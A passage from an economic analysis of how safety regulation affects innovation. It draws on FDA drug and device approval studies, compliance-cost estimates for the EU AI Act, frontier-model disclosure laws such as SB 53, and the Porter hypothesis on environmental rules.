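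The ban also affected work outside programming. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an earlier paper by the same team, reported that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed companies. Losing access to a four-month-old chatbot for four weeks can hardly explain a gap that large. Either investors feared much longer or wider restrictions, which would make most of the gap an effect of uncertainty, or something else was moving those shares in April 2023.

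## Safety approval in medicine

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve each new drug and high-risk medical device before it goes on sale. Companies can sell most AI products without such approval. People who want licences for AI point to the FDA's system as a model. *Certified Safe* (2024), for example, draws on it when urging governments to consider approval rules for frontier models. Opponents point to treatments that the approval process delayed or kept from patients.

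### Approval and liability

A drug usually goes through three rounds of trials, as Stern (2014) describes in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*. The first tests its safety in 20 to 80 people, the second looks for a benefit in up to a few hundred, and the third confirms the results in as many as 3,000. The FDA then reviews the evidence. In Stern's data, approval took an average of 23.5 months.

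For medical devices, the requirements depend on the risk:

| Class | Examples | What the maker must do before sale | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Stethoscopes | Register with the FDA | Not reported |
| II | Hearing aids | Show that the device is equivalent to one already on sale | $24 million |
| III | Pacemakers, heart valves | Win approval, with clinical evidence | $75 million |

*FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010), by Josh Makower, Aabed Meer and Lyn Denend, is a survey of about 200 mostly young companies. For high-risk devices, the companies reported that approval took 54 months from first contact with the regulator in the United States, compared with 11 months in Europe.

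Under product liability, a company can launch at once and pays only if its product injures someone who then wins compensation. Suppose a device would earn €10 million a year for the next ten years, until something better replaces it. A two-year review costs the maker €20 million in lost earnings, even if the device is safe. If the device goes on sale immediately and has a 5% chance of causing €100 million of harm, the maker can expect to pay €5 million on average. But a company that owns only €10 million can't pay more than that, so its average payment falls to €0.5 million and the victims bear the rest. Liability therefore costs the makers of safe products little, but it is a weak safeguard against small companies whose products could do great harm.

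A safety review reduces what an inventor can earn from a patent, because the patent's term starts when the inventor applies for it and keeps running while the regulator decides. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the EU's device rules, reports a model in which three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development for the European market by about 13%.

### Fewer drugs after 1962

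In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress began to require proof that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the results in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs based on a new chemical fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–1962 to 16 in 1963–1970. The number of other new drugs, which combined existing ingredients, fell from 298 a year to 94.

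The figures for new chemicals are the better evidence that the law mattered, because they had held steady at around 40 a year and then dropped to 17 right after it. The number of other drugs had already fallen from 352 a year in the mid-1950s to 239 in the four years ending in 1962. Neither count has a control group, so a worldwide shortage of new ideas could also have contributed to the declines.

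Peltzman concluded that the law had kept useful drugs off the market as well as useless ones, because ineffective drugs made up no smaller a share of new drugs than before. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile, he put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in illness and deaths that the missing drugs could have prevented. Whether he is right depends on how well anyone could judge a drug's value without the trials the law required.

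*Peltzman Revisited* examines two recent cases. Faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits, which supports Peltzman's view that delay can do great harm. In 2017 Congress renewed a programme that made it easier to sell generic drugs, which are cheap copies of existing ones. More companies then entered the market and prices fell. The paper estimates that this discouraged innovation, presumably because copies reduce what the inventor of a drug can earn, but that consumers still gained overall. Approval rules that slow down copies can therefore protect the inventors of new drugs.

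### The first device of its kind

Approval delays some products more than others. The first drug for a disease took 19.3 months to approve on average, compared with 23.5 months for all drugs. By contrast, the first high-risk device of a type took 22.5 months, compared with 18.1 for all high-risk devices. Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) estimates that the first device of a type spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in approval than those that followed. The delay added more than 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market. OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015) reports that Stern's analysis covered 847 approvals of 249 types of device between 1977 and 2007.

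Stern found little evidence that the first device of its kind waits longer because its technology is unfamiliar. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it put some newer designs into categories of their own. The first device in each new category still waited longer for approval than later ones, although the FDA had known the technology for years.

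It mattered more whether companies knew what evidence to submit. The FDA received its first application for a drug-coated stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, in 2002. It published its criteria for judging these stents in 2008, after approving four. Across nine types of device, approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the FDA published such criteria. Some of that drop may have come from the experience the FDA had gained by then.

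Competitors therefore learn for free what pioneers paid to find out about the regulator's requirements. Among makers of heart and artery devices, the share of firms short of money was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. Poorer firms might avoid being first even without a regulator, since a new type of product is expensive to develop. But slower approval for the first product gives them another reason to wait for another firm to go first.

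### How much testing is enough

Until recently, Europe approved high-risk devices on less evidence than the United States did. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used this difference to estimate the value of the extra American testing. They studied coronary stents from 2004 to 2013. In Europe, private certification bodies checked that a stent was safe. The FDA also required proof that it worked, which often meant a large randomised trial.

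European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from, compared with 11 for American doctors. Stents that reached both markets arrived in America ten months later than in Europe, a much smaller gap than the 43 months implied by the companies' survey. Of the European products, 81% never reached America, but those products made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used, so counting products exaggerates what American patients missed.

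Americans also had better evidence. Researchers had published a trial for 85% of the FDA-approved stents, with 1,313 patients on average. For the stents sold only in Europe, the figures were 20% and 280 patients.

Grennan and Town tested whether doctors valued this evidence by looking at stents that were on sale in Europe while still in American trials. European doctors used these stents more over time, and their use became steadier, as one would expect if they were learning from the trials. Neither change occurred with stents that were not in American trials. Doctors apparently learned almost nothing from everyday use, because nobody systematically recorded how patients with each stent fared.

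Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to find the best length for a trial. A longer trial makes doctors more certain about the products they use, but it delays good products and costs about $1.6 million a month, which stops some from being launched. In the model, the best policy was 16 to 17 months of testing beyond what Europe required. American practice was statistically indistinguishable from that.

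The answer depends a good deal on the assumptions. In the table, total surplus means the value patients get beyond the price, plus companies' profits. Each range runs from the result when the model assumes the cost of trials keeps products off the market to the result when it assumes it doesn't.

| Assumption | Best extra testing | Gain in total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 16–17 months | 3.9–6.3% |
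| Europe also learns from American trials | 6–13 months | 1.0–2.7% |
| Trials cost five times as much | 0–17 months | 0–6.3% |
| New products vary half as much in quality | 0–1 month | 0–0.1% |
| Trials are five times as informative | 9–11 months | 12.6–14.5% |

Europe benefited from strict American testing requirements without imposing them itself. If the United States had required as little testing as Europe did, the benefits of stents in Europe would have been an estimated 6.4% lower. In 2017 the EU began to require more evidence on high-risk devices, both before and after they go on sale.

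Grennan and Town contrast their result with Peltzman's, but the two studies measure different effects. The stent model takes the inventions as given, so it leaves out any devices that companies don't invent because trials are long. If long trials do discourage invention, the best trial is shorter than the model suggests. The study also can't show whether basic safety tests are worthwhile, because both regions required them.

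### Lighter rules for established devices

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) comes closer to measuring the effect on invention. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device into a less strictly regulated class, and later products of that type need less evidence. Rogers compared these devices with three control groups: devices with a similar record of innovation, devices for similar illnesses, and devices that the FDA reclassified only later.

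| After the move | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | At least +140% | +62%, not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| Firms entering for the first time | +600% | +72% |
| Price of related procedures | No clear change | −32% |
| Hospitalisations | Possible rise | −61% to −71% |

The 600% increase in new firms starts from only about one per type of device every ten years, and the estimate uses only 12 types. When human coders instead of a language model matched devices to procedures, the estimated fall in prices was only about 13%. The evidence on quality is reassuring, though. After devices moved from Class III to II, later inventors cited the new patents two to three times as often. The move also raised submissions of new devices by about 850% among the least experienced companies and 50% among the most experienced.

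Submissions rose immediately, partly because companies brought out devices they had already developed or were selling in Europe. Patents rose gradually over several years, as one would expect from new research.

Rogers attributes the surprising fall in injuries after the lightest regulation to liability. A company with a Class II device could defend itself in court by arguing that it had met federal requirements. The move to Class I removed that defence, so injuries became more expensive for the maker. Two findings fit this explanation. Safety improved most at large firms, which can't easily escape a claim through bankruptcy. It did not improve for another group of devices that the FDA moved in 2015, whose makers had already lost the defence.

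These results apply to established devices with good safety records, because the FDA chose such devices to move to a lower class. Rogers estimates that a move from Class III to II stops adding risk about 30 years after a type of device first appears, and a move from Class II to I after about 63 years. The 63-year estimate is uncertain, because the link with age could be due to chance when Rogers measures injuries another way.

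### What lawsuits do to invention

Liability can also change the kinds of devices companies develop. In late 2009, the media reported that CT scanners had exposed patients to too much radiation. Galasso and Luo, in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, found that the publicity led to more inventions that reduced the danger and more new products overall.

Actual lawsuits temporarily slow companies down. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. A company was about 40% less likely to submit a new product of the same type while it was defending a mass lawsuit, which took about seven years on average. Lawyers advise companies to be cautious about redesigning a product during a case, because the change can suggest that the old design was defective.

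The company's other products were unaffected, its patenting did not slow, and submissions recovered soon after the case ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones. Uncertain liability had a narrow and temporary effect on these companies, whereas Abiri writes that it "creates paralysis".

Lawsuits did more damage to innovation when they hit a supplier. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and patients with its implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had the money to pay. Large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of all kinds of implants. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) found that patents on implants fell by 36% relative to other medical devices, even excluding jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits. Patents on polymers did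 not fall. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that do not design or make the implants, and implant patents began to recover gradually four to five years later.

Earlier research reviewed by Galasso and Luo found that higher liability was associated with more innovation. In the 1980s, large American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. Device patents later fell in states that reduced doctors' liability. A company that designs a product can respond to the threat of lawsuits by making the product safer. DuPont did not design implants and earned little from them, so it had more reason to leave the market.

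### What carries over to AI

Galasso and Luo think the supplier problem could easily arise in AI and robotics, because the harms are hard to predict and start-ups may go bankrupt before paying for them. A developer that sells one general-purpose model for thousands of uses is in a similar position to DuPont. If courts held it responsible for every medical chatbot built on its model, it might refuse medical customers and keep the rest. But the 1998 exemption would fit AI less well, because polymer suppliers had no part in designing an implant, while a model's developer determines much of what the chatbot says.

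Stern's findings suggest that an AI regulator should publish its criteria before it requires approval. *Certified Safe* similarly lists several steps for governments to take before they apply approval rules to frontier models. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* applies Stern's analysis to medical software and finds that a lack of knowledge can keep start-ups out of the market. Criteria for general-purpose models would be difficult to write. According to Stern, the FDA could not write trial rules broad enough to cover both pacemakers and breast implants yet specific enough to be useful, and a language model has far more uses than either. A regulator could more easily set a test for one danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, than decide whether a model is safe and effective in general.

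Another difference is that developers often replace AI models within a year, so an 18-month review, the average for high-risk medical devices, would outlast many of them. Rogers's evidence for lighter rules comes from products that had been in use for decades, so it is of little help for AI models.

Grennan and Town warn against applying their estimate to other products without knowing how uncertain those products' quality is and how quickly people learn about it. They also find that if monitoring after sale were free and doctors learned as much from it as from a trial, the extra testing before sale would be unnecessary, and total surplus would rise by 15% to 18%. This result may matter more for software than for stents, because an AI company can record how people use its model and change it within days, whereas a surgeon can't easily replace a stent. But a developer can't recall a model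 that people have already downloaded, and the developer's records may not show harm that happens elsewhere.

The stent model also measures the value of testing by what doctors choose for their patients, who bear most of the risk. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI system may never have used that system, so their losses would not affect what its customers choose. Regulators who applied the same method to AI would therefore require too little testing.

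## The first evidence on AI safety laws

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells a high-risk AI system will have to meet certain duties before the system goes on the market. In most cases the company will check its own compliance, as the European Commission planned in 2021, so it won't wait months for a regulator's approval. The cost of these duties is the most disputed part of the act, but they have not yet taken effect. Researchers have therefore measured how firms and investors react to the expected law rather than the cost of complying with it.

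### What the AI Act requires and when

The act bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It classes other uses as high-risk because they can seriously affect someone's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's examples include software that sorts job applications, marks exams, decides who gets a loan or examines visa applications. Developers of these systems must assess and reduce the risks, use good data, keep logs and technical documents, give buyers clear information, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. The act adds no new duties for most AI systems, such as spam filters and video games.

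The duties start in stages, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | First bans; duty to train staff in the use of AI |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI; enforcement of the rules already in force |
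| December 2026 | Ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

The last two dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that deals with AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for hiring, education and credit would have started. It delayed those duties by 16 months and the ones for regulated products by a year. Lawmakers kept most of the duties but said the burden of compliance had been "heavier than expected" because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

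The Omnibus also eased some duties. An AI component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, so fewer products will be classed as high-risk. All small and medium-sized firms can now use a simplified quality management system, which the original act allowed only for the very smallest firms.

A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. That gives firms a reason to launch early and then avoid improving the product. Early launches will also make the act's effect on innovation harder to measure. Suppose companies would normally launch 100 high-risk systems in 2027 and 100 in 2028, but move 15 of the 2028 launches to 2027 to beat the deadline. Launches would then fall by 26%, from 115 to 85, even though the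 act hadn't prevented any.

### Estimates of the cost

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021 and all draw on the same research. For the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, the think tank CEPS and two consultancies priced the main duties for an imaginary AI system worth €170,000. They estimated the following yearly costs:

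- 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, or €10,977. This covers tasks such as checking data, writing documents and attending meetings.
- A fifth of a full-time post, at €12,800.
- Security testing, at €5,000.
- Extra data, at €500.

The total is €29,277, or 17% of the system's value. This figure assumes the company did none of this work before. If it already tests its software and documents its data, the law adds less to its costs. CEPS and its partners estimated that existing practice would bring the average down to €18,629, or 11%, by 2025.

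The European Commission's own estimates were lower. Its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per system, and the cost of verifying compliance at another €3,000 to €7,500. It added €5,000 to €8,000 a year, mainly for the time users would spend overseeing the system. Haataja and Bryson (2021) pointed out in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* that the Commission relied on the CEPS study but left out some kinds of cost.

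The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that had predicted second-tier status for Europe under the GDPR, estimated a far higher total cost. Its report, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the cost to European businesses at €10.9 billion a year by 2025. It also estimated that a small firm with one high-risk product would pay up to €400,000, or about 40% of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million.

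Consider a company that sells one system worth €170,000 for sorting job applications. Its cost in the first year depends on what one counts:

| What the estimate includes | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| The Commission's figures for compliance and verification | €9,000–14,500 |
| The CEPS study's duties, with some work already part of normal practice | €18,629 |
| The same duties, starting from nothing | €29,277 |
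| The same duties, starting from nothing, plus a new quality management system | about €294,000–431,000 |

A quality management system is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. Setting one up costs between €193,000 and €330,000, and maintaining it costs another €71,400 a year, according to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). CEPS thinks Mueller added the top figure to the maintenance cost to reach €400,000. The start-up group Engine gave Congress figures of over $200,000 at first and nearly $80,000 a year, which closely match CEPS's lower setup figure and its maintenance cost. Engine's figures therefore seem to apply to a firm that sells a high-risk product and has no quality system.

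ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reported that Commission staff left this cost out, reasoning that most companies making AI systems already have a quality system and that including it would be "misleading". That is reasonable for estimating the average cost, but a poor guide to what a new company will pay. Three people writing their first hiring tool would have to set up the kind of system that a manufacturer of heart monitors has had for years. The cost is also largely fixed, so a company with ten high-risk products could spread the €401,400 across them at about €40,000 each. The Omnibus should reduce the burden on small firms, but how much depends on what the simplified version requires.

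### From one system to the whole economy

The gap between the economy-wide totals has a different cause. To estimate the number of AI systems in the EU, CEPS and its partners divided forecasts of AI spending by €170,000. They then multiplied the result by the cost per system. Their yearly figures for 2021 to 2025, using the higher of two spending forecasts, add up as follows:

| Share of AI systems covered | No existing practice | Some existing practice |
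|---|---|---|
| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |

Mueller's €31 billion matches the top left figure, which treats every AI system in Europe as high-risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. Correcting that assumption reduces the total by 90%, whereas accounting for existing practice reduces it by less than a quarter.

Mueller also argued that more than a third of Europe's non-financial economy, by value, would count as high-risk. CEPS replied that the law covers particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for instance, it covers software that assesses students or decides who gets a place, but not software that plans timetables.

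The 10% share is a guess, and CEPS acknowledged that others could reasonably challenge it. In a 2022 survey of 113 European start-ups, nearly 33% thought their own system would be high-risk and another 15% were unsure, according to the French news site ActuIA. The German AI association KI Bundesverband, one of the survey's organisers, therefore put the share at 33% to 50%. At 33%, the bottom right figure in the table would rise from €2.4 billion to about €8 billion.

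Start-ups that expect the AI Act to affect them are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, and the one-third figure is a share of start-ups, not of all AI systems. Lawmakers have since narrowed the high-risk category. The final act exempts some listed systems if they pose no significant risk, and the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component.

Other assumptions could make the estimates too low. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, objected that a wage of €32 an hour was unrealistically low because AI developers and compliance experts earn high salaries. If both the hourly wage and the cost of the extra post doubled, the yearly cost per system would rise from €29,277 to about €53,000, or 31% of the system's value.

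The allowance for existing practice is also rough. CEPS and its partners assumed that information technology firms already did half of the required work and that other industries did less, depending on how much they relied on data. They also assumed that most industries would catch up over the following years. Without this second assumption, existing practice would have reduced the total by only 9%.

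The method also assumes that every AI system costs the same. A bank that spends €17 million on one credit-scoring model counts as having 100 systems, each with its own documents and tests. Compliance costs don't rise in proportion to a model's price, so this probably makes the total too high.

Mueller also claimed that compliance costs would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. This doesn't follow from a 17% increase in costs, because the effect on investment depends on how profitable the projects are. Even if investment fell by the same percentage as costs rose, the average fall across all AI systems would be about 1.7% if the law covered 10% of them. However, ITIF (2021) noted that the €31 billion excluded investment that the law deterred and entrepreneurs who left Europe. An abandoned product has no compliance costs, so the total could be low even if the law seriously reduced innovation.

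These forecasts assumed that firms would be paying by 2025, so none came true on schedule. The trade body DIGITALEUROPE later estimated the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That is less than a third of what Mueller predicted for 2025, even though DIGITALEUROPE represents the companies that pay. It estimated the cost of EU cybersecurity rules at €60.2 billion a year, about 18 times as much as the AI Act.

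### Fewer new AI companies?

A law can affect decisions years before it applies. A founder who planned in 2021 to sell a hiring tool for the next decade had good reason to consider duties that would start partway through that decade.

A master's thesis looked for this effect in Crunchbase data on more than 55,000 AI start-ups founded between 2005 and 2023. After the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the number of new AI companies in the EU fell relative to the United States. This difference-in-differences result held in several further checks, including a comparison with the rest of the world.

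The timing makes it hard to attribute the widening gap to the act. American venture investment boomed in 2021, and ChatGPT set off another boom, centred on California, at the end of 2022. Both would have widened the gap even without a European law. Crunchbase may also add young European companies more slowly than American ones, which would create a false decline in the most recent years.

The same comparison found that the GDPR had only a slight and temporary effect on the number of new AI companies when it began to apply. It would be odd if the AI Act, then a proposal that imposed no duties, did more damage than a privacy law already in force. This is possible because the act is aimed directly at AI companies, but an American boom would produce the same pattern. The data end before the EU adopted the act, so any effect they show includes founders' uncertainty about the final text.

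*AI in Business* (Ion, 2025), a master's thesis, examined companies that use AI rather than those that build it. It compared France, where the act applies, with Britain, which has no similar law, and found that the share of businesses using AI was 35 percentage points lower with the act. This difference is much too large to believe. Only about a tenth of French firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024, according to Eurostat, so the act would have had to prevent more than three-quarters of all adoption within months, before almost any of it applied. Because the thesis compares only two countries, any other difference between them could have produced the result. Ion warns that the finding covers only the first year and needs further study.

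### Medical AI

Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, looked for a decline in medical AI after the Act was proposed in 2021. They compared approvals of AI-enabled devices, patent applications and venture funding before and after the proposal, using six years of data from sources including the American FDA, a European register of medical AI products and the World Intellectual Property Organization.

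Researchers found no sustained, statistically significant change, except that averages in OECD data differed between EU and non-EU countries. That difference is weak evidence of an effect, since Europe could already have been behind before the announcement.

Approvals also respond slowly. A device that reached the market in 2022 had usually been in development for years, so its maker had spent most of the money before the Commission proposed the act. Patent applications and funding should react sooner, but both vary a lot from year to year, and a fall of 5% or 10% could easily go unnoticed in a short series. The result is therefore better evidence against a collapse in medical AI than against a modest decline.

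Europe's new rules for medical devices, which began to apply in May 2021, make the results harder to interpret. If approvals had fallen, those rules would have been at least as likely a cause as an AI law that was still a draft. Medical device makers may also have had unusually little to change to comply with the AI law, because they already had quality systems and were used to proving that their products were safe. A company making hiring software would have to change more. The study therefore doesn't contradict the finding about start-ups, most of which had no such experience.

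### What small developers report

In the 2022 start-up survey, 51% of start-ups expected the AI Act to slow their AI development, about 12% were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI, and nearly 16% expected to benefit. They were predicting the effects of a draft law, and half didn't know whether they could afford to comply.

In 2025 the App Association, a trade group for small developers, asked small technology companies how regulation had already affected them. *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that a third of developers at the European companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation, while 60% had not. Nearly 60% of the European companies reported delays in product development because of regulation, compared with 44% of the American ones.

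In the US, which has no comparable national AI law, 44% of companies report delays, so most of the European delays can't be due to the AI Act. The gap of about 16 percentage points between Europe and the US could reflect any European rule, or European managers may be more willing to blame regulation. Developers said they had changed features largely because of rules on data and safety checks, and the act's high-risk duties were not in force, so the GDPR is a likelier cause of many of the changes than the AI Act.

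The survey also doesn't show how much the lost features mattered. Lawmakers may have wanted some of the removals, for example if an app stopped collecting its users' location. The App Association has an interest in the answers. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of the association's funding came from Apple, a leading opponent of EU platform rules.

A second survey by the group, in February 2026, found that 58% of developers in the EU and Britain had delayed launches because of regulation, with average losses of €94,000 to €322,000 a year per firm. TechRound's *The EU AI Act Comes Into Force This August* cites the survey. But the 58% figure combines the EU and Britain, and British developers fall under the act only when their products reach the EU. Separate figures would have been more informative, because Britain has privacy rules much like the EU's but no AI Act.

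### Rules for frontier models

The first laws for the most capable models are already in force, and they mostly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027.

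The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this. According to the law firm Arendt, independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025 and confirmed three weeks later that it was adequate for demonstrating compliance.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
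|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it | Write it, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Approval before release | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

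SB 53 and the EU code also require a report on each new model by the time it is released. The EU's AI Office has more power than the American states. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a company to make changes. Following the code doesn't fully protect a developer, because under the Omnibus such codes create no legal presumption that a company has complied.

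There are few public figures on what large laboratories spend on these duties, but the revenue threshold in SB 53 limits how heavy the burden can be. If a company employed 20 people solely to comply, at $500,000 each including overheads, the $10 million bill would be 2% of revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.1% for one with $10 billion in revenue. Smaller developers avoid most of the cost, so the fixed-cost problem that affects high-risk products in Europe hardly arises.

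The added cost is smaller still, because leading laboratories were already writing safety plans and publishing reports on their models. Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 partly on the grounds that it would make existing practices mandatory. The law matters more when a company doesn't follow those practices. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, and published a safety report about three weeks later. A law requiring the report on the day of release would have delayed the model by about three weeks at most, and not at all if Google had started writing the report earlier.

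No prominent launch delay in recent years clearly shows SB 53 or the EU code holding up a frontier model. When companies released products late in Europe, they blamed the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act. Federal officials, acting case by case, imposed the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in mid-2026. One would expect few delays from laws that require disclosure but not approval, so their absence is little evidence of how a licensing law would work. The evidence is also early, because the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

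### Delays that companies chose

Developers also delay releases when no regulator has ordered them to. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that people could download and modify, saying it needed time to run more safety tests, and released the model the next month.

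These decisions matter when measuring a law's effect. Suppose one laboratory tests each model for eight weeks, its rival tests for two, and a new law requires six. The law delays the rival by four weeks and doesn't delay the first laboratory. Attributing all six weeks of testing to the law would overstate the delay for both. The law could also help the first laboratory, because its longer testing would no longer put it as far behind its rival.

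Voluntary and legal delays can overlap, though. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety plans, so a developer that releases a model in breach of its plan can be fined. A company that shelves a model under its own standards may be acting partly on its lawyers' advice. A $1 million fine would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size, but a public finding that it had broken its safety promises might.

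The same rule could also weaken those promises, because a company that can be punished for breaking its own plan has a reason to write a vaguer or less demanding one. SB 53 would then delay fewer releases, but only because it had led companies to set standards that were easier to meet.

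## Rules that increase or redirect innovation

Regulation can also make some inventions more profitable. Suppose engineers at a cement company can work on one of two projects. The first would save €1 million a year in wages. The second would cut carbon emissions by 50,000 tonnes a year, which saves the company nothing if it can pollute for free. If the company needs a permit for each tonne, the second project saves €500,000 a year at a permit price of €10 and €1.5 million at €30. At the higher price, the engineers switch to the second project, so the rule changes which invention the company makes but not how many.

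Economists use the term "directed technical change" when prices or policy steer innovation towards particular technologies. The idea goes back to John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. A rule that makes pollution or personal data more expensive should have the same effect. The slight shift towards data-saving AI patents after the GDPR is one example.

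### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991 Michael Porter of Harvard Business School made a bolder claim, that strict environmental rules can make a country's firms more competitive. One of his examples was the chemical company DuPont, which developed a less harmful substitute for CFCs when governments phased out those gases. Because Porter's idea was ambiguous, Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, separated it into three claims:

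- The weak version holds that regulation prompts certain kinds of innovation, as firms look for cheaper ways to comply. The innovation may still cost firms more than it earns them.
- The narrow version holds that only certain types of regulation do this, namely those that set a goal and let firms choose how to reach it.
- The strong version holds that regulation pushes firms to find profitable ideas they had overlooked, so that they end up better off than before.

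If a rule costs a factory €1 million a year and leads its engineers to a process that saves €400,000, that supports the weak version. The strong version requires savings of more than €1 million. Some writers use the labels differently. Meyers and de Streel, for example, use the narrow version to mean that regulation changes the direction of innovation without necessarily increasing the total.

### Evidence for the weak version

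Jaffe and Palmer tested the link between regulation and innovation in American manufacturing from the 1970s to 1991. When an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 10%, its R&D spending rose by about 1.5% soon afterwards, but its number of patents did not change. Industries that spent more on pollution control did less research than other industries, mainly because high-tech industries do a lot of research and pollute little.

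The extra R&D is consistent with the weak version, but firms may have taken the money from more promising projects. A count of all patents wouldn't show such a switch. An earlier study by Jean Lanjouw and Ashoka Mody counted only environmental technology patents and found that they rose one to two years after compliance costs did. Together, the two results suggest that regulation redirected American inventors more than it increased their output.

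The EU's carbon market is a better test because it has a control group. Since 2005, large power stations and factories have needed a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The rule applies to individual plants above a certain size, so a company with one big plant may need permits while a similar company with several small plants does not. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) matched regulated companies with unregulated ones that had similar resources and patent histories, then compared their patents before and after 2005.

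| Group | Estimated increase in low-carbon patents |
|---|---|
| 3,428 regulated companies with a good match | 36.2% |
| All of the roughly 5,500 regulated companies | 9.1% |
| All applicants at the European Patent Office | Less than 1% |

The percentages shrink because the same extra patents are a smaller share of a larger total. Regulated companies outside the matched group held about three-quarters of all regulated companies' low-carbon patents, and the 9.1% figure in effect assumes that the carbon market did not influence those companies.

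Regulated companies also patented slightly more in other fields, so the low-carbon inventions do not seem to have displaced others. But low-carbon patenting was rising rapidly across Europe at the time, and the carbon market accounted for only about 2% of the increase. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no clear response among 12,000 companies likely to supply or buy the technology. Permits cost only about €10 a tonne on average in the market's first five years, and sometimes close to nothing. They have cost far more since 2021, so the effect may have grown.

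### Does flexibility matter?

Jaffe and Palmer couldn't test the narrow version because the American environmental rules in their data usually prescribed the method as well as the goal. *Environmental policy, innovation and performance* tested it with data on individual factories. Performance standards, which limit pollution but leave the method open, made firms more likely to invest in environmental research, while rules that required a particular technology did not. This supports the narrow version, but environmental taxes had no significant effect, even though they leave firms at least as much freedom as performance standards do.

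*Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (2024), a later meta-analysis of 58 papers, found that environmental regulation, including flexible rules, generally increased green innovation.

Flexible rules can also reduce the need to invent. In 1995 the United States replaced its older rules on sulphur dioxide from power stations with tradable permits. Patents on sulphur control then fell sharply, although for a few years inventors patented more ways to improve scrubbers, the devices that remove sulphur from smoke. Many power stations met their limits by burning coal with less sulphur. Similarly, most of the early emissions cuts in Europe's carbon market probably came from running gas-fired power stations more and coal-fired ones less. Both programmes let companies choose the cheapest way to cut emissions, which was often an existing method.

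### Why economists dispute the strong version

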